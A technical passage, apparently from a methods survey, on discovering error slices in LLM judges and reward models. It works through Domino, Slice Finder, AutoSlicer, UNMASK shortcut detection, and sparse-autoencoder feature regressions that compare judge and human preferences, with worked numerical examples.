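For reward models trained on pairs, influence embeddings lead directly to one of the options in the table. The following step applies the argument of Wang and colleagues to the Bradley–Terry loss and is an original derivation, not one taken from their paper. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the last-layer representation, $r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y)$, and write $d = h(x,y^{w}) - h(x,y^{l})$ for the difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The loss of a pair is $-\log\sigma(w^{\top}d)$, its gradient with respect to $w$ is $-(1-\sigma(w^{\top}d))\,d$, and the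 similarity of two pairs is

$$\big(1-\sigma(w^{\top}d)\big)\big(1-\sigma(w^{\top}d')\big)\; d^{\top}d' .$$

The representations enter only through their differences, so any term that depends only on the prompt and is added to both cancels out, as the offset $c(x)$ does in the reward. The factors in front give misordered pairs more weight, with a factor of 0.73 when the preferred response trails by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The opponents of a slice would be the human comparisons that did most to cause its errors, and a developer could then check them. Finding them requires the reward model's parameters and training comparisons. A developer who only prompts an LLM judge can't do this, because they have no access to its training data.

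### Why random response order breaks Domino's error terms

Pairwise judges usually see the two responses under neutral names. In the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the judge must answer A, B or C (for a tie) and must not let the order of the responses influence its decision. Evaluators often also randomise the order so that a preference for one position doesn't consistently favour one system. If they then record the label and the prediction as positions, Domino's two error terms no longer measure error within a cluster. The argument that follows is an original derivation from Domino's likelihood and ranking rule.

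Take a cluster formed from prompt embeddings, so that the order of the responses has no effect on membership. Let $Y$ be the position of the better response and $\hat Y$ the position that the judge chose. Random order gives $P(Y=1) = 1/2$. Let $a_1$ be the judge's accuracy when the better response comes first and $a_2$ its accuracy when the better response comes second. Then

$$P(\hat Y = 1) = \tfrac12 a_1 + \tfrac12 (1-a_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a_1 - a_2),$$

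and Domino's ranking score for the cluster is

$$\sum_c |\hat p(c) - p(c)| = |a_1 - a_2| .$$

The error rate, $1 - (a_1+a_2)/2$, doesn't appear in the score. A cluster where the judge is right 95% of the time when the better response comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second has an error rate of 20% and scores 0.30. A cluster where the judge guesses at random in both orders has an error rate of 50% and scores 0. Domino would rank the first cluster higher because the score now measures the judge's preference for a position.

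If the judge has no such preference, every cluster has $p = \hat p = (1/2, 1/2)$, no matter how often the judge is wrong. The label and prediction terms then multiply each item's likelihood in every cluster by the same constant, $(1/2)^{2\gamma}$, so they don't affect the comparison between clusters, and the method reduces to ordinary clustering of prompts.

This happens because Domino keeps separate tables for labels and predictions, whereas an error is a mismatch between the two on the same item. An ordinary classifier's errors in a slice often go in one direction, such as missed fractures, so the tables differ. Unless the judge favours a position, randomising the order of the responses makes errors in the two directions equally common, so the tables match.

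Domino could partly get around this by placing several clusters on the same region, one for each combination of label and prediction, which its starting point and high $\gamma$ encourage. But each failure would then be split into two clusters with about half of the errors in each, and the correct verdicts from the same region would be in other clusters. Embedding the difference between the responses causes a similar split, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the difference and moves the pair to the opposite side of the space.

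The repair is to renumber the responses after the judge has given its verdict, so that the one it preferred always comes first. The prediction is then always 1, and the label is 1 if the judge was right and 2 if it was wrong. For a cluster with error rate $e$,

$$\hat p = (1, 0), \qquad p = (1-e,\; e), \qquad \sum_c |\hat p(c) - p(c)| = 2e .$$

The clusters are now ranked by error rate. In the likelihood, the prediction term is always 1 and the label term is $(1-e_j)^\gamma$ for a correct verdict and $e_j^\gamma$ for an error, so the two terms reduce to a single error term. Differences between responses also have a consistent sign because they are always the chosen response minus the other one. Renumbering doesn't require running the judge again, but it hides any preference for a position, so the original order should stay in the data as a separate property to check.

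A high $\gamma$ can still put a region's errors and its correct verdicts in separate clusters. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces this separation. Evaluators can also assign items to the finished clusters by embedding alone, so that the error rate counts the correct verdicts again.

Putting the human-preferred response first in each pair, instead of the judge's choice, would give the same score of $2e$, but different clusters if the embedding is the difference between the responses. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, which is better in 100 of 200 pairs. With the human choice first, the pairs form two groups of 100, one where the longer response is better and the judge is always right, and one where the shorter response is better and the judge is always wrong. With the judge's choice first, all 200 pairs form one group with a 50% error rate. Putting the human choice first isolates the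 failure more sharply, but assigning a new pair to a group then requires knowing the right answer. Putting the judge's choice first requires only the judge's verdict, so it works on unlabelled data, and the group's error rate gives the chance that such a verdict is wrong.

Neither arrangement covers ties or pairs on which the judge chooses a different response after a swap, because the judge has no preferred response to put first. These pairs need their own category. Spotlight and the method of Yu and colleagues avoid the problem with the error terms because they use one number per item, and an error counts the same in either order. They still need a consistent order if the embedding is a difference. Order also doesn't affect the similarity formula for influence embeddings if $x$ is the difference between the responses, because swapping them reverses the sign of both $x$ and $y-p$ and leaves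 their product unchanged.

### Choosing the loss and the amount of data

Spotlight works better on a reward model if it uses whether the model ordered each pair wrongly instead of the margin loss, which makes its objective a weighted error rate. Pairs with two equally good responses could still fill the first region Spotlight finds, so evaluators can remove pairs on which human annotators were split before searching.

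Human-labelled data for judges are usually much scarcer than the data in these experiments. d'Eon and colleagues searched 20,000 reviews, so a 5% region contained the equivalent of 1,000 reviews. Rao and Callison-Burch had 521 human-checked fields for their citation judge, with 102 disagreements. Dividing those fields into 25 clusters would leave about 21 fields and 4 disagreements in each, and the highest disagreement rate could easily be due to chance. A 5% region would contain about 26 fields, fewer than the 39 entry-type fields on which the judge nearly always disagreed with the person. That slice could be found without an embedding, by counting disagreements for each field name already in the data.

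## Searching combinations of readable conditions

A judge's log usually has fields besides the text, such as the language of the prompt or the number of turns in the conversation. The citation judge's worst slice was defined by a single value of one such field, the entry type. Other failures occur only when several values combine, as in Polish prompts about law. A search can go through these combinations without an embedding, and every slice it returns has a readable description.

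### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool for classifiers that work on tabular data. Each slice is a conjunction of conditions that each fix the value of one field, such as language = Polish and topic = law. Slice Finder first cuts numerical fields into ranges, since few items share any exact value. In fields with very many values, it keeps the most frequent ones and pools the rest.

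It then compares each slice $S$ with its counterpart $S'$, which contains all the other items, and computes an effect size:

$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\psi(S)$ is the average loss on the slice and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

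A slice's effect size depends on the loss on its counterpart as well as on the slice itself. One of Chung and colleagues' classifiers predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was higher on people in professional occupations (0.45) than on men (0.41), but the effect size was larger for men (0.28 against 0.18). The counterpart of men is women, on whom the average loss was only 0.22.

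Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups that may differ in size and variance:

$$t = \frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S|+\sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

The effect size measures how large the difference is, while $t$ measures how hard it is to put the difference down to chance.

The possible slices form a lattice, with single conditions on the top level, pairs of conditions on the next, and so on. Slice Finder searches it one level at a time. It computes the effect size of every slice on the level, then runs a significance test on those whose effect size reaches a threshold $T$, starting with the largest slices. It adds the slices that pass to the results and doesn't extend them, because a narrower slice would be smaller and harder to read. It extends every other slice by one condition to form the next level. The search stops when it has found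 as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to extend.

### An example with a judge log

Suppose a log holds 4,000 pairs of responses for which people have picked the better one. It records the prompt's language (five values), its topic (eight values), the number of turns (three ranges) and the length of the longer response (three ranges). The error signal is 1 when the judge picks the wrong response and 0 when it picks the right one, so the average loss is the error rate $e$ and the variance is $e(1-e)$. The judge is wrong on 40 of the 100 Polish pairs about law and on 10% of the pairs in every other group.

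| Slice | Pairs | Errors | Error rate | Error rate on all other pairs | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 500 | 80 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 0.18 |
| Law | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.22 |
| Polish and law | 100 | 40 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.74 |

For the last row, the calculation is

$$\varphi = \sqrt2 \times \frac{0.40-0.10}{\sqrt{0.24+0.09}} = \frac{0.424}{0.574} \approx 0.74 .$$

With $T = 0.4$, the value that Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, neither Polish nor law qualifies on its own. The search extends both and, on the second level, finds their combination, which has a $t$ of about 6.1.

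Slice Finder adds no further conditions to this slice, so if nearly all 40 errors came from long conversations, the output would not show it. A user can look for such a pattern by raising $T$ above 0.74, which makes Slice Finder treat the slice as unproblematic and add conditions to it.

Slice Finder can also return nearly the same examples more than once when fields overlap. In the census data, its first three slices were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), and the last two together cover almost everyone in the first. Slice Finder removes a slice only if dropping one of its conditions leaves a slice that still qualifies, so it keeps duplicates that come from different fields. In a judge log, slices for long responses and programming questions could duplicate each other in the same way.

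Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into parts that don't overlap. It sometimes needed many conditions to isolate a slice, and two of its top five slices in the census data contained only 7 and 5 people. To compare the methods, they chose random conditions and mislabeled half of the items that met them. The lattice search recovered these planted slices more accurately than the tree, and both did better than clustering. However, the planted slices had exactly the form that the lattice search looks for, so the result gives little evidence of how often real failures have that form.

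### Controlling false discoveries during the search

The four fields in the example produce $6 \times 4 \times 4 \times 9 - 1 = 863$ possible slices, since each field can take any of its values or be left out of the description. If the judge's errors were unrelated to these fields, about 43 slices would still appear significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by the number of tests, but Slice Finder doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run. It instead uses alpha-investing, which treats the permitted rate of false discoveries as a budget. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) sets out the rule. A test at level $\alpha_j$ subtracts $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ from the budget if the slice fails it, and adds at most $\alpha$ if the slice passes, so each discovery allows more testing later.

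With a starting budget of 0.05, Slice Finder can test the first candidate at a level of $0.05/1.05 \approx 0.048$. The Polish law slice passes easily and raises the budget to 0.10. Slice Finder's policy is to stake the whole budget on every test, so, taken literally, if the next candidate fails, nothing is left for later ones. A policy that always keeps half would leave 0.05. Chung and colleagues chose to stake the whole budget because their ordering puts large slices first, and these are more likely to be real.

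The procedure keeps the expected number of false discoveries to roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected number of discoveries. However, the analysis behind Slice Finder's version assumes that the tests are independent, which is not true when slices share items. Slice Finder also tests only slices that have already reached the effect-size threshold on the same data, so every candidate looks bad before it is tested. Testing slices on separate data, which a later section covers, avoids this selection problem.

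The significance test mainly removes small slices. When the counterpart is large and the two variances are similar, $t$ is close to $\varphi\sqrt{n}$ for a slice of $n$ items. Among slices that just reach an effect size of 0.4, one with 100 items has a $t$ of about 4 and passes at the 5% level, while one with 16 items has a $t$ of about 1.6 and fails.

### AutoSlicer

Slices quickly become tiny as conditions are added. In the example log, the 360 possible slices with four conditions contain 11 pairs on average. A slice of 8 pairs with 4 errors has an effect size of 0.97, higher than that of the real failure. If the judge's error rate is 10%, about 1 in 200 slices of that size will have at least 4 errors by chance, so one or two among 360 would not be surprising.

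*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) lets the user set a minimum slice size, which also reduces the number of slices to check. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so once a slice is too small, the search can skip everything below it in the lattice. On a dataset of 3,621 electricity records, raising the minimum from 1 to 50 items removed 58% of the candidates.

No such shortcut exists for error rates, because a slice with an ordinary error rate can contain a narrower one with a high rate. AutoSlicer therefore puts the slices that failed the significance test in a priority queue and extends those with the lowest p-values first, on the assumption that they are the most likely to contain a significant slice. On the electricity data, this order found 90% of the significant slices within 14,000 candidates, compared with about 20,000 for a level-by-level or random order.

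On 3,918 census records, an exhaustive search tested 63,861 slices of up to three conditions and found 303 significant ones. A limited search with the priority queue tested 10,784 slices and found 258 in about 4% of the processor time. It is unclear how many of these slices are real, because Liu and colleagues used a p-value threshold of 0.01 and describe no correction for the number of tests. At that threshold, several hundred of the 63,861 slices could pass by chance. They also left the minimum slice size at 1 in these runs.

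AutoSlicer has no effect-size threshold, which changes what it would find in the example log. With 4,000 pairs, the small differences for Polish ($t \approx 3.5$) and law ($t \approx 3.8$) are both significant. Like Slice Finder, AutoSlicer doesn't extend a slice that has passed, so it would report these two broad slices and never test their combination, where the failure lies. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the values of $t$ would fall to about 1.7 and 1.9. Neither slice would pass at the 0.01 level, so both would enter the queue near the front and lead to the right combination. More data would therefore give a less precise answer, which an effect-size threshold prevents because effect sizes don't grow with the amount of data.

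AutoSlicer accepts measures other than an average over items, which is an advantage when testing judges. If a judge gives yes-or-no grades, AutoSlicer could search directly for slices with a low true-positive rate, where the judge misses most of the bad responses. It estimates each measure's uncertainty by recomputing the measure on random resamples of the data. Liu and colleagues used 20 resamples in their experiments.

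### Writing conditions for free text

The fields in a log cover little of what a judge reads. They don't record whether a response opens with an apology or hedges its main claim. A developer who suspects that bulleted lists matter can add a column that counts them, but a search through columns can't combine conditions that nobody has thought to record.

A language model can propose the missing columns. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses LLM judges to compare items in pairs and a statistical model to turn their reasons into readable features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each feature as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. They designed the method to find shortcuts in text classifiers, meaning surface patterns that correlate with a label but are irrelevant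 to the task.

UNMASK first shows GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five patterns, each with a description and an executable test. One test for natural language inference checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never", "no" or "don't".

Generated code often contains mistakes, so UNMASK runs each test on the examples that inspired it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the description, the code and the results. If the code doesn't match the description, GPT-4o rewrites it, up to twice. UNMASK also merges duplicates, first by comparing descriptions and later by checking whether two tests are true of mostly the same examples. On the inference dataset MNLI, 625 proposals shrank to 172 distinct tests.

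UNMASK then looks for associations between the tests and the labels in 70% of the data. It measures an association by the odds ratio. The published figures for negation words imply that they occur in about 316 of every 1,000 contradictions and in about 280 of every 2,000 other pairs, which gives

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{316/684}{280/1720} \approx 2.8 .$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5. It also applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least this uneven, and corrects for the number of tests. A pattern must then pass again on the remaining 30% of the data. UNMASK discards patterns that cover nearly every example of a label or predict the label poorly. It groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the highest combined score for strength, coverage and precision (the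 share of examples with the pattern that have the associated label).

### Checking whether a classifier uses the pattern

A pattern can predict the correct label in the data even if the classifier ignores it, so UNMASK tests the classifier's behaviour in two further steps. First, it takes examples that have the pattern but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often than when the pattern is absent. Second, for patterns that pass, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping their correct label. The Python test checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

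UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this test to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models often trained as classifiers. On MNLI, they verified 9 of the 10 patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis had the largest effect, 11 to 15 points depending on how overlap was measured. Removing negation words from the hypothesis had an effect of 7.9 points. Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by hand.

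The three patterns that only BERT used all concern contradictions. In one, the premise contains a word such as "there" or "is" and the hypothesis contains "no" or "none". Ravuru and Srivastava tested both classifiers on the same edited examples, so the difference in results can't come from the data.

The pattern that failed on both classifiers is less informative. It combines words such as "always" in the premise with words such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava cite its failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. But they had only 27 edited examples to test it with. The average drop on BERT was 7.4 points, close to the effect of negation words, which passed with 421 examples. They estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time,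 so BERT may well use the pattern.

They also ran UNMASK on two sentiment datasets, where it found words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and the classifier used none of them. The edits changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. Since they had to preserve the sentiment, they replaced one way of expressing it with another. So the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, and the result suggests that editing alone doesn't produce large effects.

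A person checked 100 accepted GPT-4o edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. A larger uncertainty is that when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper bound on the effect of each. In a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns passed this way on BERT, but one failed when GPT-4o removed it alone.

In the toxic comments, the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, whereas UNMASK's written conditions covered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, although it never saw those annotations. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using groups defined by these conditions, accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

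### UNMASK on RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery and replication steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. Most of its prompts have four responses, one chosen as correct and three rejected (*RewardBench 2*, 2025), so the base rate of rejection is about 75%. The table gives some of the associations that UNMASK found.

| Subset | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio | Precision |
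|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, refusal phrase in the response | Chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Math | The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
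| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 0.84 |

In the sixth subset, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

The precision figures are easy to misread without the base rates. The precision of 0.82 for long responses in Focus is only 7 points above the 75% of all responses that are not chosen, whereas the 0.47 for section headers in Factuality is nearly twice the 25% that are chosen. The length pattern is strong because short responses are chosen so often. Its precision and odds ratio together imply that about 58% of responses with 300 words or fewer were chosen, compared with 18% of longer ones.

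Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model on these data, although they write that the method "recovers known reward-model biases". The associations are between patterns and the benchmark's correct answers, so they are not scoring errors. Some may be what the benchmark intends. DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, writes in an overview that Safety tests whether a reward model can tell which requests to refuse, so a refusal is often the right answer. It also writes that the Focus responses came from varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The instructions that produced the off-topic responses may also have made them longer.

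Other patterns reflect individual prompts. In Ties, the names of the Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter* are associated with chosen responses (odds ratio 3.60). Ravuru and Srivastava call this topic-specific noise. If responses to the same prompt were on both sides of the split, such a pattern could replicate without holding for any other prompt. Splitting the data by prompt would prevent that.

The findings show how a reward model could score well on Focus by preferring short responses, without recognising whether an answer stays on topic. Some of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised verbose answers, which could raise their scores on this subset. To find out, an investigator would have to score the responses with the reward model and compare its error rates on pairs where the chosen response is shorter and pairs where it is longer. A model that relies on length would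 make most of its errors in the second group.

The same change turns UNMASK into a slice discovery method for judges. Its tests become columns in the log, the judge's errors replace the labels, and Slice Finder searches for combinations such as "more than 300 words and topic = law". For pairwise judges, a condition can also compare the two responses, such as whether the judge's choice has more bullet points than the other response. Showing that such an attribute causes the errors requires edited responses, which a later section covers for reward models.

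### What conditions and clusters can express

Any item can be checked against a condition, whether the judge was right or wrong about it. Once a search has found "Polish and law", anyone can find every matching item in new data and compute the error rate. Clusters are harder to reuse, especially if the clustering used the judge's errors and so separated them from the correct verdicts.

Conditions also express counts, thresholds and exact comparisons well. A judge might fail on responses with more than three bullet points, or whenever the better response is the shorter one. Text embeddings may barely reflect these differences.

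Clusters can group texts that share no words or recorded fields. A judge may fail on answers that sound condescending or miss the point of a question, and no short piece of Python will detect these. Ravuru and Srivastava list meaning, topic and style among the shortcuts that their method can't capture. Conjunctions also can't express "or". If a judge fails on Polish, Czech and Slovak, Slice Finder has to find three separate slices, each possibly too small to pass its test, while an embedding might place the three languages close together.

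Chung and colleagues found that clusters in the census data had an average effect size of about 0, but this is little evidence about methods such as Domino, because they clustered items only by similarity and ignored the classifier's losses. An investigator can combine clustering with a search over readable conditions by adding each prompt's cluster number to the log as another field. Slice Finder could then return a slice such as "cluster 12 and more than 300 words".

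A readable description can still be wrong. UNMASK describes one of its verified patterns as contradictory absolute terms in the premise and the hypothesis. The pattern's code returns true when exactly one of them contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", so it matches a premise with "never" and a hypothesis with no absolute term. People who read only the description would misunderstand what the classifier responded to, though they can check the code.

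For properties that code can't test, a language model could fill in the columns by reading each response, but it makes errors too. Ravuru and Srivastava compared three models with Python tests on ten simple patterns. The best, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time on compound conditions. For a property such as a subtle factual error, no code can check the model's answers. If the model that fills in the column misses the same factual errors as the judge, the column will be false on exactly the items where the judge fails, and the search won't find the slice.

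## Finding the response features that drive a judge's preferences

A response usually has several properties that can affect a judge's verdict. For example, it may be long, use bullet points and decline part of the request. Clustering puts such a response in a single group, and a written condition tests only for a property that a person or a language model has already described. A sparse autoencoder learns recurring properties from the embeddings, and a regression then estimates how much each one counts towards a verdict.

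### Sparse autoencoders

A text embedding may consist of 1,536 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, give the equations for a common version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

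The first step computes one number for every direction on the list, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining direction by its number and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum $\hat x$ is as close as possible to the original embedding $x$. Researchers call each direction a feature and its number in $z$ the feature's activation.

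The limit on $K$ is meant to make the features readable. If the network can use only four directions for each text, it does best when each direction captures something that many texts share, such as the difference between answering and refusing. The training objective doesn't involve the judge or its errors, so the features only describe the texts.

### Learning features from human preference data

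Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied this idea to pairs of responses that people had compared. They embed both responses, subtract one embedding from the other, and train an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, and about four are active for each pair. Activations can be negative, so a feature for emojis is positive when response A has more of them, negative when response B does, and zero when they have the same number.

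To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high activations and writes down what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times with different samples. GPT-5 mini then takes each description and 300 other pairs, and marks which response fits the description better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). The correlation between these marks and the activations is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that fidelity isn't significant after correcting for the number of features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the data vary most.

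The last step is a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Without $\ell$, a feature such as "gives more detail" would get credit for the general popularity of long answers. From the fitted regression they compute a change in win rate, which is how much likelier a response is to win when it has the feature than when the other response has it, at the same difference in length.

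They ran the method on seven datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (visitors to a website compare chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
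| HH-RLHF (conversations collected by Anthropic) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The strongest preference found in LMArena was against refusals. In the pairs with the largest activations, the refusing response was often right to refuse a toxic request, while the winning response often contained unsafe content. Reversing the labels of 1,000 such pairs and retraining a reward model raised its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

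These regressions explain human labels. A reward model trained on LMArena may learn to penalise refusals, but checking this requires the model's own scores.

The features also explain only part of the human labels. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features achieved ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena, and averaged 67% across the datasets. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored 0.789, a regression on the full embedding differences scored 0.647, and the 32 features scored 0.587. About 70% of the features' shortfall was therefore already present in the embeddings, and no autoencoder trained on them could recover it. Adding terms that combine the prompt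 with the response raised the regression's score from 0.647 to 0.674, so some of the unexplained preferences depend on the prompt.

To check whether the features match people's reasons, Movva and colleagues used 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment for which annotators had explained their choice. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The 33.3% figure is high because broad descriptions, such as one about practical suggestions, fit many explanations.

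### Comparing the judge's weights with people's

A judge and a person can agree on how two responses differ but disagree on which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 language models and seven people compared two responses. Every model or person that saw a difference rated A warmer and B more direct. Fifteen of the 21 models preferred A overall, while four of the seven people preferred B. The case is only an illustration, because the human majority is the smallest possible and response A is cut off in the source data.

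An investigator can look for such differences systematically by running the regression twice on the same pairs, once with the human verdicts and once with the judge's. The features and lengths are identical in both runs, so a gap between the two values of $\beta_j$ suggests that the judge and people weigh feature $j$ differently.

Random errors in the human labels can also create gaps. Suppose a fraction $f$ of human verdicts are slips that reverse the person's real choice. A true probability $p$ then appears in the data as $f + (1-2f)p$, so every change in win rate is multiplied by $1-2f$. With 20% slips, a real effect of 20 points appears as 12. A judge with the same preferences and no slips would seem to weigh every feature too heavily. But slips shrink all effects by the same factor and can't reverse their signs. The features to investigate are therefore those where the judge and human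 effects have opposite signs, or where the ratio between them is far from the ratio for most features.

A single regression on the disagreements estimates the gap directly. This is an original derivation, not part of Movva and colleagues' method. If the judge and the person decide independently once the properties of the pair are fixed, dividing the judge's odds by the person's gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge A, person B})}{P(\text{judge B, person A})} = (\alpha^{J}-\alpha^{H}) + (\beta_j^{J}-\beta_j^{H})\,z_j + (\gamma^{J}-\gamma^{H})\,\ell ,$$

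where $J$ marks the judge's coefficients and $H$ the person's. For example, if people choose the response with bullet points 45% of the time and the judge does so 60% of the time, the judge alone chooses it in $0.60 \times 0.55 = 33\%$ of pairs and the person alone in $0.40 \times 0.45 = 18\%$. The judge is on the side of the bullet points in 65% of disagreements. Any quality that both weigh equally cancels out of the formula, even if nobody measured it. And since the human verdict is the reference label, the disagreements are the items that the earlier searches counted as errors.

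The human coefficient is an average over people with different preferences. Movva and colleagues found a clear overall preference for lists over paragraphs in Community Alignment, but estimated that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A judge that favours paragraphs disagrees with the average preference but agrees with that minority.

### From a feature to a slice

A coefficient applies to every pair in the data, so it doesn't yet pick out a slice. It does so when the gap between judge and people depends on the kind of prompt. Movva and colleagues have a regression that can serve as a template. They tested whether groups of annotators weigh a feature differently by giving each group $g$ its own adjustment $\delta_{j,g}$:

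$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta_j+\delta_{j,g})\,z_j + \gamma\,\ell\big).$$

A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the adjustments improve the fit by more than chance would. The original groups were attributes such as age and country. To find slices, an investigator would instead let $g$ be the prompt's topic and fit the regression to the disagreements.

Suppose a feature separates confident answers from hedged ones, and 10% of the pairs with one of each have medical prompts. The last column assumes, as above, that the judge and the person decide independently.

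| Prompts | People choose the confident answer | Judge chooses the confident answer | Judge favours the confident answer when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 35% | 70% | 81% |
| All others | 65% | 70% | 56% |
| Together | 62% | 70% | 59% |

When topic is ignored, the judge seems to overvalue confidence slightly, by 8 points. Splitting the pairs by topic shows a gap of 35 points on medical prompts and 5 points on all others, so medical prompts account for over 40% of the overall gap though they make up only a tenth of the pairs. The slice is the set of medical pairs on which the judge chose a confident answer over a hedged one, and people would reject the judge's choice in 65% of them. Evaluators can find such pairs in new data without human labels. However, 18 features and 8 topics make 144 combinations, so the tests need a correction for false discoveries, as in Slice Finder.

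The sustainability result in the first table shows why the prompt matters. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that responses lost because they raised sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that learned a general penalty from these labels would make errors on prompts where sustainability is relevant.

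### Concepts behind the verdicts of three LLM judges

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) estimated feature effects for judges and people side by side. It combined 27,734 pairs from LMArena, Community Alignment and PRISM (another collection of conversations about values), again without questions that have one correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair. The study then compared five ways of extracting 32 features. The AUC measures how well all 32 features together predict GPT-5.1's verdicts, and the results for the other two judges follow the same pattern.

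| Method | Features with a valid description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the difference between responses | 4 | 0.63 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the difference | 18 | 0.61 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, keeping the 32 features that best predict the judge | 7–17 | 0.63 |
| Principal components inside a network trained to predict the judge | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder inside that network | 4–6 | 0.81 |

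The methods that predict the judge best produce features that are hard to describe. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the trained network's higher AUC to a nonlinear relation between the embeddings and the verdicts. But the network also takes the prompt as input, which the first three methods do not, so preferences that change with the prompt could account for part of the increase. The method with the most readable features achieves only about a third of the network's gain over chance, so those features don't capture most of what can be predicted about GPT-5.1's verdicts.

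Each judge agreed with people on 68% to 71% of pairs and with the other two judges on about 82%. All three judges favoured responses that stress concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people disfavoured them. Random errors in the human labels can't explain this reversal. Both the judges and people disfavoured responses that frame a situation as a chance for personal growth instead of attending to emotions, but the effect for people was at least 7 points less negative.

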